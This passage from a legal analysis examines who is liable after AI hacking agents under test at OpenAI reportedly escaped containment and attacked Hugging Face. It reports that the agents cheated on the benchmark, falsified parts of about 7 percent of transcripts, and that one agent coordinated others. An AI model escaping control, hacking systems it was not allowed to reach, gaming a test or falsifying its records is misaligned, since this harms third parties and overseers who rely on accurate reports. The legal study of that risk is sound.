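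Records would be of limited help to Hugging Face. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale, so a court could not simply assume that the rest were accurate.

### Treating the agents as employees or subordinates

Respondeat superior fails at the first step because the agents were not persons and owed Hugging Face no duty. If a court treated them as employees anyway, it would have to decide whether the attack was within the scope of their work. According to Voss, Weil thinks the agents were pursuing exactly the goal OpenAI had set, but by forbidden means. But OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of what its models could do, and cheating on the test defeated that purpose. The reasoning in *Bushey* avoids this dispute. It would make OpenAI liable because unauthorized hacking is plainly a characteristic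 risk of testing hacking agents.

Command responsibility does not apply, since it covers only international crimes. If a legislature extended it to hacking, prosecutors would first have to show that the agents could be subordinates and had committed a crime, which Spadaro would deny. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the tests, so it probably had something like effective control. What it knew would then matter most. Under the test for civilian superiors, a manager who ignored a clear sign that agents had escaped could be guilty, but one who missed it would not be. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI either ignored or missed such a sign, without saying which.

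The agents also organized themselves to some extent. METR describes one that sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. It came closer to giving orders for the cheating campaign than any human did, but it cannot bear responsibility for them.

### Officers and the company's culture

California has not named any OpenAI executive as a defendant. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not help California, because hacking is not a public welfare offense. OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation, so a shareholder could try to sue its directors and officers for poor oversight. The shareholder would have to prove bad faith, and OpenAI had at least some monitoring and safety policies before July. Executives who ignored the July intrusion would have a weaker defense, but in August the company said it would slow model development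 while it overhauled its research systems. In a separate suit about ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, alleging reckless and willful conduct.

California's case is essentially one of organizational fault. The state alleges that the company put growth before safety, broke its own rules and failed to act on warnings, and it does not need to show that any one employee was guilty. The Unfair Competition Law allows this because the state is suing over business practices. The same evidence would not support an American criminal conviction for hacking, which would require an employee who intended the break-in.

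Australia's corporate culture rule could supply the missing intent if the culture that California describes led to the offense. Prosecutors would also have to treat the employees who started the tests as having caused the unauthorized access, which no court has done. Under Bant's theory, the frequency of incidents would matter most. Eighty losses of control in a hundred tests would suggest that OpenAI was running a system that usually escapes, while eighty in a million would suggest a risk that it had failed to eliminate. Even at the lower rate, OpenAI may have been reckless if it kept running the tests without fixing the causes.

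### Strict liability

Porcaro, like Weil, would treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Testing hacking agents fits this category much better than running a freight agent does, because few companies do it and the danger is plain. Some evidence also suggests that the danger remains even when a laboratory takes care. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

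This argument is in tension with California's. If the attack happened because OpenAI left out ordinary precautions, as the complaint alleges, it is not evidence that such tests are dangerous even when a company takes reasonable care. Both claims could still be true, since better monitoring might have stopped this attack without making the tests safe in general. The larger obstacle is that the rule covers physical harm, which a break-in does not cause, so a court or legislature would have to extend it.

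According to Voss, Weil would also require developers to carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally. Most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a product, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer was involved. OpenAI could probably pay for the damage from this attack without insurance, but a smaller laboratory running the same test might not be able to.

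### One company in both roles

OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the agents, so the case will not show how courts divide liability between a developer and a deployer. OpenAI could try to shift some of the blame to the supplier of the software through which the agents escaped, or to the benchmark's creators for including impossible tasks, but neither decided to run these models with reduced safeguards or was responsible for watching them.

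If a security firm had rented the same models and run the same test, a court would have to divide the fault between the models and the firm's poor containment. Lior told Axios that leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That share could be large for a firm that had switched off the safeguards itself.
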